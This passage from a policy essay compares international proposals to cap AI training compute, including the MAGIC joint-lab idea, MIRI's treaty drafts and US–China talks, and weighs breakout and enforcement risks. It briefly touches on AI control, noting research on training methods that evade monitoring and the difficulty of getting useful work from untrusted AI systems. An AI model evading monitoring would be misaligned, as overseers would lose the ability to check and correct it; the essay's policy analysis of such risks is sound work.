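These leaks would make breakout more dangerous. In a breakout, a state leaves or cheats on the agreement and trains above the cap by itself. According to Emery‑Xu and colleagues, governments would ask before accepting limits how soon they would discover a violation, how soon it could change the balance of power, and whether they could stop it before it did. They would also want to know that they would be no worse off if the agreement collapsed.

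Whether the other members could stop a state from breaking the moratorium depends heavily on the chips it already has. A data centre the size of Colossus 2, running at 40% of its top speed, would take less than three weeks to perform 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's cap. The other members would have to detect the run, agree on a response and carry it out in that time. If a scientist returning from the lab brought home a method that needed a tenth of the compute, the state could train an equally capable model in about two days. If a spy had copied a finished model from the lab, the state would not need to train one.

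States usually enforce agreements by threatening to retaliate against violators. With AI, one successful violation might make the violator too powerful for anyone to punish. If MAGIC, the permitted lab, were far ahead of every state, this danger would be smaller, because a violator would have to match MAGIC's best systems before gaining a decisive advantage. But during one of MAGIC's long pauses, a state that ignored MAGIC's safety standards might overtake it with a single large training run, so MAGIC's caution would make it a weaker deterrent.

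### Compliance inside China

If China's leaders signed the treaty, their regulators, provincial governments and companies would still have to carry it out. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan from Control AI, would give each country a regulator with adequate independence from political decisions and the power to stop training runs or dissolve companies. China has no tradition of regulators that independent. Its regulators answer to the Communist Party and work alongside ministries that promote AI. Under pressure, they might let a favoured company under-report one training run after another until it was well above the cap.

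Local officials in China would have their own reasons to overlook violations, because their careers depend partly on growth and investment. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air quality monitors to protect their industries. Provinces now have AI businesses to protect, such as the speech-recognition company iFlytek in Anhui and the data centres of Guizhou.

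Compliance with China's pollution rules improved after Beijing sent inspectors who bypassed local authorities. A treaty could rely on the same kind of central inspection, with foreign experts taking part. China's civilian nuclear industry is a precedent, since international inspectors already work there with two Chinese agencies that are technically competent but not politically independent. Party committees inside AI companies could also help enforce the cap if China's leadership wanted them to.

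China's central control would not help if its leadership decided to break the moratorium. China has more reason to comply while it needs foreign chips, so a treaty would have to offer benefits that remained valuable after China could make its own. These might include access to the lab's best models and a senior role in running the lab.

Chinese negotiators could raise similar doubts about the United States. American states compete to attract data centres, and a new president can reverse a predecessor's policy. The federal requirement to report large training runs lasted less than 15 months.

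### US–China talks in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments are discussing AI, but they have not agreed to limit its development. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Former officials quoted in the article said the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government can therefore have good reasons to join talks without wanting a treaty.

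Chinese and US officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but the Trump administration uses that term for AI in general.

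Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

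Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This restricts how armies use AI but leaves both countries free to build more powerful systems. According to AsiaOne, Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. MAGIC requires nearly the opposite, that the leader give up its lead in return for safety.

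Together, norms for military use and American chip controls look most like an early form of NPT+. GCSP sees the limited agreement on extreme risks as a promising start, because governments regulating aviation and nuclear safety also began with narrow, practical measures. Nuclear history is less encouraging for a joint lab. Decades of such measures produced hotlines, inspections and smaller arsenals, but the great powers never handed their weapons programmes to an international body.

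An incident channel could still be useful under a future cap, since a government could use it to explain a suspicious training run before others assumed the worst. But the channel would depend on each side reporting honestly, and a cap would also need independent checks. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they still have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle.

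## Why most later cap proposals left out the lab

Researchers and campaigners have kept proposing worldwide limits on AI since the MAGIC paper appeared, but few of them would let a joint lab exceed those limits. The nine proposals compared below all date from after October 2023, and each calls for a worldwide limit on AI training or a ban on superintelligence. They include the best-known plans but are not a random sample, since supporters of a halt wrote most of them. They take four approaches to the lab:

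- One joint lab may train models above the limit.
- An international agency studies powerful AI but must obey the limit itself.
- Officials may approve particular training runs above the limit, whoever carries them out.
- There is no joint research body, and governments create at most a regulator or an inspectorate.

### Miotti's treaty draft

Miotti published the treaty draft in November 2023, a month after the MAGIC paper. The draft contains no exemption for a lab, but Miotti called MAGIC "concrete and promising" in its introduction, so he had not given up on the idea. Article II obliges every state to prohibit civilian and military development above the cap. It separately prohibits AGI and superintelligence, however little compute they need.

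Under Article VI, states promise only to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency. Nuclear-armed states made a similar promise about disarmament in the 1968 NPT and still have their weapons. The cap could therefore be in force for years before the agency existed. Meanwhile, a yearly conference in Geneva would review the threshold.

The agency could lift the compute cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy AGI and superintelligence. But Article II separately bans AGI, and Article VI doesn't let the agency lift that ban, so states would apparently have to amend the treaty before anyone could legally build AGI.

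### Other plans from 2024 to 2026

The campaign group PauseAI wants world leaders to agree on a pause at a summit. It would welcome a pause by the United States alone, or even by California, where many of the leading companies are. But it does not expect any country to accept a competitive disadvantage for long, so it wants a treaty. Its proposed agency would resemble the IAEA and would approve large training runs but not carry out any itself.

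Unlike most later proposals, Control AI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) includes a joint international research body, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). In the plan's first phase, countries would pass laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would create international institutions, including GUARD, that could survive rivalry between states. In the third, scientists would develop a way to measure intelligence and learn to engineer AI that is safe by design. One early reader understood the plan as a version of the Manhattan Project with "a ban on competitors". On that reading, Control AI had restored the lab that Miotti's treaty draft left out. The same reader suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to win over the industry.

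In his 2025 essay Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed hard limits on compute. An international agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could offer something close to proof of safety. Aguirre also relies heavily on liability law. Executives could face criminal penalties for the worst negligence. Ordinary liability rules would apply to developers who kept to a tenth of the limits or less.

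*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a "conditional" treaty. Once a developer exceeded a compute threshold, auditors would examine its models, security and management, and a network of government safety institutes could pause a project that was too risky. The treaty's threshold resembles MAGIC's danger threshold, but there is no moratorium threshold above it. A developer that passed its audits could keep building larger models, so it would not need an exemption.

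The tens of thousands of people who signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence asked for a prohibition, but the statement is too short to specify any institutions.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy of 2026 keeps the international lab. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes a ban on building or running AI above certain capability levels outside a system monitored by a joint organisation and its member states. The permitted levels would change over time.

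### MIRI's two drafts

MIRI has written the most detailed proposal, in two versions. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for the 2025 book by MIRI's leaders. The second is the November 2025 paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

Both prohibit training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors could monitor and pause them. Smaller runs would need no permission. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to cross that threshold by accident.

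Both versions also settle what to do about existing models, which the MAGIC documents left open. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 and accepted that nobody could recall those already released to the public. Companies could keep using existing models but could not train any of them further in a run of more than 10^23 FLOP, about 0.02% of the compute used to train Grok-3. If a company split a large update into smaller runs, inspectors would review each run above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse the later ones. MIRI also closed the loophole in Miotti's definition of FLOP by counting 16-bit and lower-precision arithmetic.

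States would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Inspectors would check that operators were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. If the inspectors could not be sure, operators would have to switch the chips off. Members could use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against states that built superintelligence anyway or were about to.

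The November agreement restricts research as well as training because better methods reduce the compute that training requires. MIRI assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so inspectors would have to look for clusters a third as large each year. A single discovery can speed this up. According to one estimate MIRI cites, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. The agreement covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training methods that evade monitoring. Officials would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list.

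These rules would still allow much safety research. Each attempt in the automated alignment experiments by Chen and colleagues used about 1/14,000 of the compute at which monitoring begins. But the rules would make it very difficult for MAGIC to do its main task, finding a safer design for a general system, because research on a design good enough to compete with today's models might be prohibited. The website draft was stricter still, restricting all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

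### Exceptions for training runs

MIRI allows exceptions to the 10^24 limit for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Unlike MAGIC's exemption, which covers one institution, these would cover approved activities, so a company or university could apply for one. The two versions give the power to grant these exceptions to very different people.

The website draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and ten elected states would serve two-year terms. An exception would need a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, so the elected states could approve one even if all five permanent members, including the United States and China, objected.

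Raising the limit for every developer in the world would be easier than approving one medical project, which would require ten votes. The agency's head could propose a new threshold, and if the council failed to reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present could approve it. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. It makes little sense for the broader change to require fewer votes.

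MIRI's November draft agreement removed this problem by replacing the 15-seat council with one that would initially have two members, the United States and China. A technical body would grant exceptions and change the thresholds, and either country could veto its decisions. A co-author explained online that the draft had moved away from a highly centralised authority and left most of the verification to the leading states.

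The change better protects each great power from being outvoted, but it weakens inspections of suspected secret sites. The council would have to agree unanimously before inspectors could visit one, so either country could block visits to its own sites. The other country would then have to rely on its spies and satellites, whistleblowers, and the permanent monitoring of declared data centres.

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) describes a further check in which on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP. The technical body could still authorise specialised runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes.

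### How many plans left out the lab

| Proposal | Treatment of the lab | Who could exceed the limit | What could change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty (2023) | Research agency | Nobody | The agency, with compelling evidence of safety |
| PauseAI (2024) | No lab | Developers with approval | Better evidence of safety |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Joint lab | Probably GUARD | Scientific progress during a halt of about 20 years |
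| Keep the Future Human (2025) | No lab | Nobody | An agency, given near-proof of safety |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) | No lab | Developers that pass audits | New research on risk |
| MIRI's website draft (2025) | Exceptions by vote | Anyone with ten of 15 votes | A majority of the council members present |
| MIRI's November agreement (2025) | Exceptions subject to veto | Anyone with permission | The technical body, unless either power vetoes it |
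| Superintelligence statement (2025) | No lab | Nobody | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (2026) | Joint lab | The joint organisation | Periodic adjustment |

Seven of the nine later proposals give no single lab the exclusive right to exceed the limit. Some of the nine share an origin, and counting only the latest full plan from each organisation removes Miotti's treaty, MIRI's website draft and the superintelligence statement. Four of the remaining six have no exclusive lab. "Most" is accurate for this sample, but two more plans with an exclusive lab would make it wrong.

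Support for the lab has not steadily declined. Miotti left it out of the treaty in 2023, but Control AI included a joint research body in 2024, and in 2026 the deterrence strategy proposed giving such a body control of most frontier chips.

Other authors have kept a joint lab and dropped the cap. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of middle-ranking states, which it calls "AI bridge powers", could build frontier models. Its aims include protecting their sovereignty and economic competitiveness while the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute. Belfield combines a US-led project with an inspectorate and a non-proliferation agreement, but mainly wants governments to know about frontier training and supervise it. Authors have tended to choose the cap if they worry about extinction and the lab if they worry about dependence on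 America.

### MIRI's stated reasons

MIRI lists a joint global project among the alternatives to its November agreement and rejects it mainly because nobody knows how to align advanced AI. MIRI also doubts that a lab's director would keep refusing dangerous proposals, which is another reason to reject it.

Its second reason is time. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the agreement, said that a plan for American companies to race ahead of China might leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. MIRI wants an agreement that could last for decades if necessary. This supports a long cap, which MAGIC would also have, so it counts against the lab only if the lab would tempt governments to resume training too early.

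MIRI also doubts that advanced AI could do the missing safety research. Early AGI might not be able to solve the hardest problems quickly, and a more capable system would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also have to trust the AI's work or find a way to get useful work from a system they didn't trust. An exempt lab would be most valuable if some systems above the cap were capable enough to help and still controllable. MIRI considers it irresponsible to gamble that such systems exist.

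The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments succeeded, which weakens this argument somewhat. But the agents worked on faults that researchers could already measure, and they ran on a commercial model that needed no international exemption.

### Inspectors before laboratories

A 2026 forum post calls a CERN for AI a distraction and argues that governments should start by agreeing on red lines, then create an IAEA-style agency to check that everyone observes them. Its author helped draft the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for binding international limits on the most dangerous uses and abilities of AI.

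The author believes that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research, and that if catastrophe could be months or years away, governments should stop the most dangerous work before building a new scientific institution. The author also expects an inspectorate to be much easier to create than a merger of rival companies, citing the fairly smooth creation of the European Union's AI Office.

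Red lines already have some support. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable. China's premier, Li Qiang, has said that AI development needs a red line. At the 2026 summit in India, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis called for a body like the IAEA, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for red lines with enforcement.

This support is weaker than it looks, because each company at Seoul would choose its own thresholds, and the author admits that OpenAI's red line for self-improving AI is inadequate. The post also counts President Trump's June 2026 order as progress because it requires the National Security Agency to define a threshold for dangerous hacking ability. But that threshold is secret, so foreign inspectors could not use it.

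The post also gets one precedent backwards when it cites nuclear control as a case in which states agreed on rules before setting up an institution. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT gave it new work, as the notes to MIRI's website draft point out. This suggests that governments could set up inspectors before agreeing on a red line or a cap, which would help the inspectorate's supporters. It also shows that an agency can exist for years before the great powers accept the limits it is meant to check.

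The author would welcome a pause in which the leading companies merged their work, so the post is a strong argument against another competing lab but a weak one against MAGIC, which would come with a pause. Its claim about research also applies better to the start of a moratorium than to the end. Governments can stop a training run without knowing how to align superintelligence, but they would need that knowledge to lift the cap safely.

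### Other likely reasons

Authors may also have had unstated reasons for leaving out the lab, such as that a ban is easier to explain. The forum author recalls that the drafters of the red lines appeal even left out an inspectorate, mostly because it sounded too technical and might have lost them support. The superintelligence statement may omit institutions for the same reason. But the forum author also thinks "let's build together" is a more attractive slogan than a ban, so simplicity cannot be the whole explanation.

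Distrust is another likely reason. MIRI expects the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A joint lab would also require them to share their best methods and agree on who controls the results, and it would carry the risks of a monopoly. Leaving out the lab avoids these problems, but both countries would still need enough trust to admit foreign inspectors to their most valuable data centres.

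Inspections could also begin sooner than a lab, which would need a site, staff and trade secrets from companies before it could do anything useful. In MIRI's staged plan, the United States and China start with a joint declaration and limited disclosures about chips, then test ways of verifying how data centres use them, and only then agree on a ban. Inspectors could adapt some methods from the IAEA, which already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. However, MIRI warns that remote monitoring of chips is not yet secure, so an early inspectorate would need people permanently on site.

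### How a cap would end

Supporters of a lab can reply that these plans explain how to stop AI development much better than how to resume it. The November agreement has no expiry date. MIRI suggests conditions for lifting its restrictions, including years of demonstrated success in alignment research, wide agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Another condition is a globally monitored development project, so a joint lab might return at the end of the moratorium. The agreement's articles include none of these conditions, and no institution has a duty to meet them.

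The vetoes could also keep the cap in place after it was no longer needed. If scientists agreed on a safe method while American companies still had better chips and more experience, China might refuse to lift the cap because the United States would regain its lead. A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large AI clusters. Other members could still attack its projects if it tried to build superintelligence.

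People debated this problem online after MIRI published the agreement. One critic preferred a "controlled takeoff", in which an international regime would let developers build more capable AI slowly. The critic accepted that a halt might have to last decades but did not think this was certain. In the meantime, researchers would benefit from smarter AI assistants, more compute and stronger models to study, much of which MIRI's restrictions would deny them. The critic also reported that such regimes often broke down in war games, so the time they provided might run out.

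A defender replied that MIRI's agreement already creates a body that can change the rules, and that officials could judge safety cases once scientists had credible ones. The defender argued that any more specific plan written now would be guesswork, and that the people in charge later would know more. As an example, the defender imagined a government safety team that needed a lot of compute for an experiment. The team would apply to the international body, independent scientists would confirm the need, and the body might commission a data centre for the work.

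That would amount to a temporary lab with an exemption, and the critic replied that the world would be back in a controlled takeoff once the body began approving AI development. Both sides would let an international body approve dangerous work if the evidence was good enough. But under MIRI's agreement someone would have to apply for an exception, whereas MAGIC would have a permanent staff and budget to find the evidence.

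Whether that advantage is worth the danger depends on how fragile the cap is and how much time the lab would save. Suppose that the cap has a chance h of collapsing each year, that a collapse is as bad as a disaster inside the lab, and that the lab would bring a solution k years sooner. The lab is worth having if its own total risk of disaster, x, meets this condition:

x < 1 − (1 − h)^k

If a cap has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting 20. A lab that cut the wait from 20 years to ten would be worth any risk below 40%. If it saved only two years, its risk would have to be below about 10%. MIRI would put the risk far above either figure for a lab that tried to build superintelligence with today's methods. But MAGIC's rules would forbid the lab from trying until it could show that doing so was safe, and if the lab spent most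 of the moratorium waiting, it might save no time.
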